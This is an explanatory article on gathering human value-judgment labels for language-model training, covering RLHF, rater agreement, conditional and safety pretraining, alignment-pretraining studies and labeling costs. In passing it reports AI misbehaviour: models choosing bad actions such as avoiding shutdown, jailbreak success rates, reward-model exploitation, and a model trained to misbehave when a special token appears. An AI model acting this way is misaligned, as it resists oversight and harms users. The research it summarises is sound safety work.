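# Collecting human value judgments at pretraining scale, and the limits in fields that need experts

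## What a value judgment label is, and why anyone would want billions of them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is the unit in which models process text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Developers train a model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. In this stage, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this process many times.

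*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports pretraining one model on 32 trillion tokens and a larger one on 33 trillion, or roughly 25 trillion words. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on new plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

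A larger problem than rambling is that pretraining teaches a model to predict good and bad text alike. A corpus may contain a forum post that recommends antibiotics for a cold and, just beneath it, a nurse's reply that antibiotics do nothing against a virus. Pretraining improves the model's predictions of both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A value judgment adds a record of which text people endorse.

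A value judgment label is a recorded human verdict on a text, an action or a decision. Evaluative data is any training data that consists of these verdicts, whether somebody collected them on purpose or other activity left them behind. It isn't sharply separated from ordinary text, because prose like the nurse's reply can itself be a verdict. Pretraining corpora are full of such prose, but it has no marker that the training procedure could use to determine which of the two posts to favor.

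### The forms a label takes

Most labels take one of four forms. In the table's everyday example, taken from Lambert's textbook, someone writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. In the invented medical example, someone reports chest tightness since morning and asks whether it can wait until Monday.

| Form | Replies to the nervous speaker | Replies to the person with chest tightness |
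|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Helpful" | "Unsafe" |
| Score | 4 out of 5 | 2 out of 7 |
| Preference pair | The warm reply is better than the blunt one | The reply that urges emergency care is better than the one that suggests rest |
| Rubric score | Offers one concrete step (3 of 3 points), stays brief (0 of 1): total 3 of 4 | Urges emergency care (10 of 10), asks about pain in the arm or jaw (0 of 5): total 10 of 15 |

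One person can give several value judgment labels to the same response. Labelers for Ouyang and colleagues scored a response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made something up or gave harmful advice.

For training, though, developers mostly use preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. One reason is that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write the better one, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook. Labelers often also record how much better the response is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice, but developers usually discard the degree and keep only the winner.

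Comparing answers in pairs is convenient, but as Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. This hardly matters for two poems, but two replies about chest pain may both be dangerous, and the label will still mark one as better.

A rubric deals with this by listing what a good answer contains. Someone then scores a response against these written criteria, which are usually weighted. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a test of how well language models handle conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes it, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 distinct criteria. A rubric score carries far more information than a thumbs-up, but writing the rubric takes physicians' time before any scoring can begin.

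Some preference labels involve no human judgment. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe 200,000 preference pairs for one of their models. They made each pair by combining an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and marking the strong model's answer as the winner. The method works well for improving reasoning, but nobody judged the answers, so these pairs are not value judgment labels in the sense used here. Readers can easily overlook this difference when they see reports of dataset sizes.

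### How labels become a training signal

A label covers only the responses that a person saw. During training, a model produces new responses faster than people can judge them. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score a response. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward.

Preference pairs contain no numbers, only winners and losers. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, the formula becomes:

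$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \text{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)), \quad \text{where } \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the warm reply to the nervous speaker a reward of 2.0 and the blunt reply 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the warm reply about 82% of the time. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A reward therefore has no meaning on its own, and zero does not mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

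Training compares this prediction with the label and computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler picked the warm reply, the loss is −ln(0.82), about 0.20, and the two rewards barely move. If the labeler picked the blunt one, the loss is −ln(0.18), about 1.70, and the update pushes the rewards toward each other about four and a half times as hard. Over many pairs, the rewards settle where the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

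If half of all labelers prefer each reply, the reward model fits the data best by giving both replies the same score. It does so whether everyone finds the two replies equally good or the population is evenly split between them, because it has no separate way to record disagreement.

### RLHF in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the procedure that puts the reward model to work. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the standard recipe when they turned GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT:

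1. Labelers write good responses to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model trains on these demonstrations. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers rank several of the model's responses to each prompt, and the reward model trains on the rankings. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses each.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of step 1. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all.

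In the second step, a ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent evidence, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

About 40 contractors supplied the labels. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on these labels, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The InstructGPT paper says the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

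An older worry is that preferences may not fit on a single scale. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF back to Bentham's idea that everything in life can go on one scale, and lists among RLHF's assumptions that people can measure any preference as a quantity. Some economists reject that assumption. A single reward has to combine honesty, tone, length and accuracy, and it also reflects the labeler's mood.

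### Rater agreement and Cohen's kappa

If labels are meant to represent what people endorse, it matters whether two people would give the same label. Rater agreement is the share of cases in which two people, judging independently, do so. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose labels were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Raw agreement flatters raters, because some of it would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer, then

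$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and it can fall below 0. Take two physicians who each judge the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Physician B: safe | Physician B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: safe** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Physician A: unsafe** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so $P_o$ is 0.80. Each says "safe" 80% of the time. By chance, they would both say "safe" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both say "unsafe" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so $P_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Despite the 80% agreement, physician B called half of the 20 answers that physician A called unsafe "safe."

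*An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of tumor images, gives the usual rule of thumb that a kappa of 0.6 or more counts as substantial agreement. This threshold is a convention without a theoretical basis. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 for a choice between two answers, where chance agreement is 50%.

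Experts do not necessarily agree more than other raters. In *Concordance among experts in assessing apical mucosal preservation during holmium laser enucleation*, a study meant to inform the training of AI models, six expert reviewers rated how well surgeons had preserved a lining tissue during a prostate operation. The two who agreed most gave the same rating in 68% of cases (kappa 0.44). The two who agreed least did so in 34% (kappa 0.07), which is roughly the agreement expected from random ratings on the study's three-level scale.

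Kappa has its own weakness when nearly all answers are the same. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* includes an item on which eight raters reached 97% agreement but a kappa of only 0.027 (using Fleiss' version, which handles more than two raters). Almost all their answers were the same, so the agreement expected by chance was also close to 97%. The data could therefore hardly show whether the raters were careful, and the low kappa doesn't prove they were careless. This is a problem if the rare answer is the dangerous one. Neither percent agreement nor kappa measures whether answers are correct, since two raters can make the same mistake.

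### Thousands of labels, trillions of tokens

Every label collection so far is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Human label sets usually contain thousands to millions of items. We can make the comparison for Olmo 3 because its developers published all of its data. It has up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text and the 200,000 machine-made pairs, or about one pair for every 30 million tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for everything that came after the base model, including demonstrations and long worked solutions, which is still less than 1% of the pretraining text.

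One view is that this isn't a problem, because a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, including what people approve of, and a few thousand good examples are enough to select the right behavior from what is already there. InstructGPT's success with 40 labelers is consistent with this view. Lambert grants that small datasets can change a model substantially, but he thinks the strong form of the view is wrong because harder capabilities have kept improving with more training after the base model. He also observes that preference data is sparse compared with the complexity of what it is supposed to represent. A reward model has to extrapolate from the cases people judged to all those they didn't, and where it extrapolates badly, the language model will learn to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

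Some proposals call for training models on evaluative data from the beginning, in volumes comparable to the text corpus, so that the models learn what people endorse while learning what people say. Even one label per thousand tokens of a 33-trillion-token corpus would require 33 billion labels.

Whether this is possible and worth doing depends on three questions. Can anyone gather enough labels, by paying for new ones or by finding judgments that people have already recorded? Can a developer trust the labels when careful labelers disagree about a quarter of the time? What happens in fields such as medicine and physics, where only trained specialists can tell a good answer from a bad one?

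## Ways to train a model on judgments as well as text

RLHF adds human judgment after a model has learned to predict text. Several proposals would add it earlier. They differ in what counts as a label, who supplies it and how the model uses it. In the experiments so far, software or another language model has produced nearly all the labels.

### Learning values by classifying judgments

The simplest proposal applies the reasoning behind pretraining to human verdicts. A model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people behave to predict the next word well, so it might have to learn human values to predict human verdicts well. The training data would be written descriptions of situations, each with a person's verdict, and people would keep correcting the system over a long training period modeled on childhood. Delphi, a model that researchers trained on verdicts about everyday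 situations, comes close to the classification part of this proposal. The proposal includes no estimate of how many verdicts it would take.

Such a classifier rates sentences, so somebody would have to work out how to apply its ratings to a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. The childhood, in which people correct the system, also becomes a problem if the system's abilities grow quickly, because people can't speed up their corrections to match.

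A more general objection is that the classifier's ratings become unreliable once a system optimizes for them, an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose the classifier wrongly rates one bad plan in 10,000 as excellent. That error rate would hardly matter for a handful of ordinary plans. But a planner that searches through a million bad plans and ten excellent ones would find about 110 with top ratings, and about 100 of those would be bad.

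Roger Dearnaley argues in *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* that even a perfect classifier of what people value would not ensure that a model acts on those values. In his view, language models already understand human values about as well as people do, from training on what people write, and GPT-4 already did well on tests of moral judgment. But people understand human values too, and they still lie, steal and grab power. As evidence, he cites autocrats, who had ordinary human motives and nobody to hold them back, and whose rule almost always ended badly for everyone else.

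If he is right, another billion verdicts would mostly repeat what the model has already learned. Developers lack a way to make the verdicts determine how the model behaves.

### Pretraining with human feedback

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways to pretrain a model on judgments as well as text. Deleting all the insults, private data and buggy code from web text makes a model less capable, so Korbak and colleagues looked for ways to let a model learn from bad text without imitating it later.

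They set three tasks, each with an automatic scorer. For offensive language, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For private data, a program counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. For Python code, a style checker counted violations of the language's official style guide. Despite the paper's title, no person judged any of the training text. The only human judgment came through Detoxify, which had been trained on online comments that people had labeled for toxicity.

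| Method | What happens to text that scores badly |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Training skips documents with a low average score and repeats the others |
| Conditional training | The text stays, with a token in front that marks it as bad |
| Unlikelihood training | Training makes the tokens of a bad sentence less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | The text stays but counts for less |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The text counts for less if it scores worse than the model predicted |

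Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution to training by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the sentence's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly scores matter. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a sentence with a 10% chance of being toxic ($R = -0.1$) gets a weight of 0.82 and one with a 90% chance ($R = -0.9$) gets 0.17, so the first counts about five times as much.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance between good scores and general ability. It works as follows:

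1. Split each document into sentences, or each program into lines.
2. Score each one automatically.
3. Put a "good" token in front if the score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" token if it doesn't.
4. Train the model to predict the next token of the marked-up text, exactly as in ordinary pretraining.
5. To generate text, start with the "good" token.

Ordinary pretraining fits one distribution of text, $P(x)$, while conditional training fits two, $P(x \mid \text{good})$ and $P(x \mid \text{bad})$, and the user samples only from the first. The threshold for "good" can be strict. In the toxicity task, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" token, so most sentences labeled "bad" were ordinary.

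The models had only 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. Even so, assuming about 25 tokens per sentence, each pass over that text required about 130 million scores. The average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about a thirteenth as high, after conditional training. The conditionally trained models roughly matched ordinary ones on tests of language understanding but did worse at writing working code.

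On private data, feedback worked better the earlier it began. Conditional training from the start brought the score down to 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when feedback came only in the second half of training and 0.0023 when it came only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it's easier to teach a model good behavior from the start than to have it learn bad behavior and then unlearn it.

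However, the same programs had produced these scores and labeled the training text. The scores therefore show that the models learned the programs' standard, including its mistakes, but not whether people would have agreed with it. The models also remained vulnerable to prompts designed to provoke bad output. When Korbak and colleagues had another language model write such prompts and improve them over ten rounds, the output kept getting worse, with no clear sign of leveling off.

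Conditional training offers a way to address Goodhart's law. The model produces text that resembles what passed the threshold, rather than searching for the text with the highest possible score, so it has no particular tendency to favor text that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. Some supporters argue that conditional training could replace reinforcement learning altogether. Developers would run the rater they had planned to use over a large collection of recorded behavior, reduce its output to "good enough" and "not good enough", and pretrain on the result.

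Critics answer that no such collection exists for the most ambitious uses. Developers want AI systems that can think of a new kind of business and build it into a large company without help. If nobody has tried the plan before, there is no recording to label. Amazon was the first company Jeff Bezos founded, so he had no rated examples of himself founding companies to learn from. On this view, he learned from his brain's ratings of his own ideas, perhaps a billion of them over his life. No outside labeler could keep up with an AI that learned this way, or even understand its ideas.

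Supporters suggest starting with AI advisers to executives and recording how people use them. They also suggest training models on many examples of caution, so that they treat very unfamiliar plans as harmful until someone shows otherwise. Both suggestions are sensible, but in making them supporters concede the main point, that a model trained on labeled examples is least reliable where nobody has labeled anything yet.

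### Marking conduct across the whole corpus

Dearnaley extends conditional training from toxicity to conduct in general. He first considers the simplest version, a synthetic corpus in which every character cares above all about the well-being of humanity. He rejects it because the corpus would contain no realistic human beings, so a model trained on it might badly misunderstand real people or try to change them.

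Dearnaley's revised corpus has two kinds of character: humans, who behave as they really do, and AIs, which always act for the good of humanity. Special tags enclose everything the AIs say, do or think. Whenever a human acts selfishly at the expense of others, an AI narrator points this out and explains what is wrong with it. Other tags mark passages in which an AI quotes a human. In his example, an AI reports what a bombing suspect told the police and stops quoting before the technical details. After training, developers would lock the model into the AI role.

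The labels here are the tags and commentary, which would have to cover the entire corpus. Dearnaley expects this to take a vast amount of work, most of which AI can help with. In principle, this training closes the gap between knowing and acting, since the model learns how selfish people think but never speaks as one of them. The method also assumes that whatever writes the commentary already judges conduct correctly across trillions of tokens.

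Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built something similar for harmful content only. They had GPT-4 score web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these labels, and used it to help filter 600 billion tokens, or about 60 million tokens per label. They call the labels "expert-annotated" in one passage but attribute them to GPT-4 elsewhere.

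The researchers then changed the training data step by step. To test each version, they trained the finished 1.7-billion-parameter model further on harmless math problems, because this tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Then they measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
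| Added: pages with scores of 1 to 3, rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Added: refusals based on pages with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Added: moral lessons drawn from the same pages | 20.0% |
| Added: warning tokens, with a check during generation | About 8% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model slightly less safe, probably because it then had no examples of how to respond to harmful requests. Explanations and refusals helped much more than deletion did.

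The warning tokens work much like Korbak's "bad" token. Maini and colleagues scattered them through harmful passages, at 5% of positions. During generation, a search procedure checks how probable the warning token is as the next token after each candidate continuation, and discards the half where it is most probable. When they introduced the tokens only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

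Maini and colleagues' results support a more modest claim than their description of their models as highly robust to the extra math training. Before any safety training, attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the ordinary model and 11% of the time on theirs. Safety training brought both rates close to zero, but the math training raised them again to 38.8% and about 8%, undoing most of the safety training's effect in both models. Safety pretraining was valuable because it kept the attack rate lower after the math training, but it didn't make the effect of the later safety training last.

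Starting safety interventions earlier in pretraining isn't always better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues started them after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training tokens. With ordinary generation, models were often most robust when the interventions began 20% to 60% of the way through. Starting at the beginning worked best when the generation procedure steered toward safe text.

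### Writing verdicts into the text

A verdict can also be written as ordinary prose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included stories, news articles, lecture transcripts and other documents about AIs that resist a temptation, such as avoiding a shutdown. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action in such situations, a model trained without the documents chose the bad one 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On a second set of questions, for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, the rate of bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. The model trained with the documents scored two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

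This result rests on far fewer judgments than the volume of text suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the dilemmas, each with an aligned and a misaligned option, and other models turned each one into about 2,800 documents in which the AI chooses well. The 7.5 million documents therefore repeat 2,671 verdicts, all from a model. Narrower aims may need even less text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes only 2,200 training documents, which associate compassion for sentient beings with the model's role as an assistant and deliberately leave out any explicit moral instruction.

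*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) is closer to Dearnaley's commentary. The team started with a constitution, a written statement of the values an assistant should have. A language model then wrote first-person reflections on 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus, and cited the relevant articles of the constitution. The documents included every one that Maini's classifier had rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and added only about 0.55% to the training text. People reviewed sample reflections while the team was choosing and tuning the model that wrote them.

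The resulting models, with up to 3 billion parameters, followed the constitution more closely and chose better in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the comparison models ranked learning and creativity highest. But the benefit shrank when later training on dialogues didn't match the character the models had learned in pretraining. Evidently a model can learn a set of values and still not apply them as an assistant, which is another example of Dearnaley's gap.

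These studies disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the final 1% of training. After all later stages, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had documents throughout training. Their organization has since moved away from full pretraining runs, according to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, because midtraining, a short stage at the end of pretraining, can be enough. Minder and colleagues found that midtraining was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards, but didn't change its values. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting at the first token was about 4 percentage points in their smaller model and 19 in the larger one.

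OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 report with Korbak as lead author, adds a negative result. The researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice's documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning. The model still did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues had used, but in realistic conversations and tasks it behaved no better overall than a model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs.

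OpenAI's experiment came closest of the three to the way developers build commercial models. But it used only 340 million tokens of documents and added them late, so it doesn't refute the case for starting early. Minder's models never went through reinforcement learning, and none of the three studies shows that values from early pretraining survive it.

Young reports using a special token with a larger model, of 120 billion parameters. The model was midtrained on documents that describe AIs as misaligned in a mode that the new token switches on, and aligned otherwise. The model's misbehavior followed the same pattern.

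### Verdicts from a stronger model

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, bring reinforcement learning into pretraining itself. They cut the corpus into chunks of 128 tokens and use a finished model to help train a new one:

1. The new model takes the preceding text and writes up to 16 continuations.
2. In some versions, a finished model also rewrites the original continuation, for example to turn an unsafe passage in a safe direction.
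3. A model judge compares the candidates for quality, safety or factual accuracy.
4. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the new model trains on it.

Early in training, the new model writes poorly, so the judge usually picks the original or rewritten text. As the model improves, the judge picks the model's continuations more often.

Tan and colleagues applied this to a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already been pretrained normally. Training for accuracy raised its average factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6, and training for safety raised its safety score from 76.9 to 91.1. Gains in one didn't carry over to the other, so developers need separate judgments for each quality they care about.

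The method requires about 61 million comparisons, because sixteen continuations per prompt make 120 pairs, and training uses 256 prompts per step for 2,000 steps. Models made all of these comparisons, and people did not label the data for the one judge that needed special training. For quality, a larger model deliberately worsened passages from the corpus, so the original was the right answer by construction. For safety, Tan and colleagues kept only passages on which a model gave the same verdict eight times out of eight. This makes the labels consistent but not necessarily correct, since a model can make the same mistake each time.

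Goodhart's law applies here because the new model trains directly toward whatever the judge rewards. When Tan and colleagues read the judge's early decisions, they found that it favored continuations that felt complete over ones that fit the context. Further training corrected this, but someone had to notice the problem first. The original human text provides some protection, since the factuality judge uses it as a reference. But the model that judged quality and accuracy during training also graded most of the final tests.

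### Steering with about a thousand labels

In *Value-Based Pre-Training with Downstream Feedback*, Ke and Fanti (2026) try to use far fewer labels. Ordinary pretraining gives the actual next token a target probability of 1. Ke and Fanti add a small second model, the task designer, which moves some of that probability to other tokens that the main model predicts are likely. The task designer learns to do this so that each training step also improves the main model's performance on a small labeled set.

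To see how, let $\theta$ stand for the main model's parameters and $L$ for its loss on the labeled set. A training step changes $\theta$ by $-\eta\, g_{\text{pre}}$, where $g_{\text{pre}}$ is the gradient of the pretraining loss and $\eta$ is the step size. For small steps,

$$L(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{pre}}) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, (g_{\text{label}} \cdot g_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $g_{\text{label}}$ is the gradient of $L$. The dot product measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. If $g_{\text{label}}$ is (1, 0), a pretraining gradient of (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.8, and the step helps with the labeled task. A gradient of (0, 1) gives 0, and the step makes no difference to it. The task designer adjusts the targets to make the dot product as large as possible, while the main model never trains on the labels themselves.

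Ke and Fanti continued the pretraining of three models on mathematical text, using 1,024 grade-school math problems as the labeled set. Accuracy on new problems rose from 19.2% to 22.7% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 56.5% to 59.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 65.3% to 66.2%, a change within the margin of error. When they replaced the label gradient with random numbers, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 54.3%, so the labels contributed to its gain. Training ran about 16% slower.

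This ratio of labels to text is attractive for evaluative data, but value judgments, unlike math problems, often have no known answer. Ke and Fanti leave preference judgments to future work. The smallest model also lost three points on a broad knowledge test, which suggests that steering toward one goal can weaken a model in other areas. Because a thousand labels would steer the whole run, errors in them would matter far more than errors in a thousand labels out of a billion.

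### Predicting the action people would call best in hindsight

Another proposal uses only prediction, without rewards. Developers would train a model on text and then on questions and answers. After that, they would give it a description of a situation and the operator's goals and ask for the best action, which the system would carry out. Because the model has learned its answers largely from people, it should predict the action that people will call best in hindsight.

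Most of the labels would be ordinary answers to questions. Some would come from events, such as the temperature four months from now, so that the model learns to predict more than human opinion. Later, people or earlier versions of the model would look back on the system's actions and record what it should have done. Supporters expect this last set of labels to be small enough for a person to review much of it.

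The proposal depends on the difference between predicting an outcome and causing it. Suppose someone tells the model, "If you answer yes, I will put the queen of hearts on the table. If you answer no, I will put down a random card. Will the card be a heart?" A system that picks its answer to be right will say yes, because that guarantees it is right. A pure predictor that expects itself to say no will say no, because it then expects a random card, and only a quarter of the cards are hearts. Supporters argue that ordinary training on text produces pure predictors, because it adjusts the model to fit the data and cannot change the world to fit the model.

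The difference is less clear when the answer affects how it is later judged. An action might harm the operator but also persuade them that it was the right choice, so they would approve of it in hindsight. The proposed remedy is to add training examples in which the system faces such a choice and acts honestly. To keep errors from building up from one version to the next, a jury of earlier versions and a human reviewer would have to agree on each new example. If all the versions tend to miss the same errors, though, their agreement does little to show that an example is sound.

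A deeper difficulty is that supporters define the best action as the one with the highest expected value, so to identify it well, the model has to do much of the searching that the proposal was meant to avoid. The proposal also relies on methods for continual learning that its supporters regard as unsolved, and it includes no experiments. Even in hindsight, people may never find out which action was best. For example, a patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it.

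## How many labels pretraining scale means, and what they would cost

A proposal to train on comparable amounts of text and human judgments is ambiguous, because text is counted in tokens and judgments in labels. It could mean as many labels as tokens, one label per passage of text, or enough labels to carry as much information as the text. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, these interpretations require anywhere from 30 billion to more than 40 trillion labels.

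### What "comparable in volume" could mean

Taken literally, "pretraining scale" means one label per token, or 15 trillion labels. People can't judge text in pieces that small. For example, nobody can say whether the word "the" in a reply about chest pain is good or bad. A developer could apply a sentence's label to each of its tokens, but a 25-token sentence would still supply only one human judgment.

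People can judge text in passages, and the number of labels then depends on passage length. Korbak and colleagues used software to score text one sentence at a time. At about 25 tokens per sentence, labeling a 15-trillion-token corpus this way would take 600 billion labels. Using 500-token passages, roughly 375 words each, would reduce that to 30 billion.

Comparing information takes more work. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A preference pair has two possible labels if labelers can't choose a tie, so its label carries at most one bit. It carries less if the answer is predictable. When one of the two answers has probability *p*, the label carries on average

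$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

In the earlier example of the nervous speaker, the reward model predicted that labelers would prefer the warm reply 82% of the time. If that prediction is right, a new label on the pair carries about 0.68 bits. When a model can already predict a verdict with 99% certainty, the label carries only 0.08 bits, so a developer needs about 12 such labels to gain one bit. If Dearnaley is right about how much models have already learned from text, many further verdicts would be this predictable. Labelers' mistakes reduce the information further.

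Other kinds of label can carry more information. A score from 1 to 7 carries up to 2.8 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 7), and the eleven yes-or-no questions that Ouyang and colleagues asked about each response could carry up to 11. The 36 preference pairs from one of their rankings of nine responses carry at most 18.5 bits in total, because nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders. Once a labeler has put A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing. Counting each pair as one bit can therefore make a dataset of such rankings look about twice as informative as it is.

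We can measure text in the same unit, using a model's loss on each token. Suppose a good model has an average loss of 2 nats per token on varied text, or about 2.9 bits. Then 15 trillion tokens carry about 43 trillion bits, and matching that would take at least 43 trillion labels, or nearly three per token.

Equal information would be a strange goal, because most of the bits in a text concern names, dates, spelling and word order, which have little to do with what people value. A physician's verdict that a reply is unsafe carries at most one bit, but it may matter more than everything else a model could learn from that reply. One label per passage is the most useful of the three meanings for estimating costs, because people can label passages.

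### How large the corpus is

Fifteen trillion tokens is a realistic size for a pretraining corpus, but no longer a large one. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion in 2024, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). For models released in 2025, the *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, 17 trillion for Trinity Large, 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. At one label per 500 tokens, Qwen3's corpus would need 72 billion labels, and the 33 trillion tokens used for the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model would need 66 billion.

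Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens with a tokenizer that can merge several words into a single token. The model's developers estimate that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers they compared. One label per 500 tokens would therefore mean 25 billion labels with Motif 3's tokenizer and over 30 billion with any of the others. A developer setting a target would do better to count words.

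### The price of 30 billion ordinary labels

For a price per label, we can use the experience of Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They built reward models at the Chinese company Skywork AI, using a mix of human labelers and model judges. They estimate that each preference pair their annotators labeled cost $0.10 to $0.70, and they report that a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The full calculation for the example corpus is:

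- **Labels:** 15 trillion tokens ÷ 500 tokens per label = 30 billion labels.
- **Cost:** 30 billion × $0.10 = $3 billion, and 30 billion × $0.70 = $21 billion.
- **Time:** 30 billion × 10 seconds = 83 million hours, and 30 billion × 5 minutes = 2.5 billion hours.

With a working year of 2,000 hours, that is between 42,000 and 1.25 million people labeling full-time for a year.

The low end is not achievable for passages of this length. At 250 words a minute, a 375-word passage takes 90 seconds to read, so reading every passage once would take 750 million hours, not counting the time spent judging them. Comparing two passages of that length would double the reading time.

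The high end of the cost estimate may be too low. A label that costs $0.70 and takes 5 minutes pays the annotator at most $8.40 an hour, while one that costs $0.10 and takes 10 seconds pays up to $36 an hour. If the slower labels also paid $36 an hour, 2.5 billion hours of labeling would cost $90 billion.

The cost would probably be higher for other reasons too. Some of the paper's authors labeled pairs themselves without pay. The team prioritized pairs with a fairly objective answer, had language models check many of those answers in advance, and threw out pairs that an annotator couldn't decide. Someone labeling an entire corpus would have to pay for the hard passages too. Liu and colleagues also found pairs that only a specialist could judge. They used language models with search tools for these because they weren't paying for experts.

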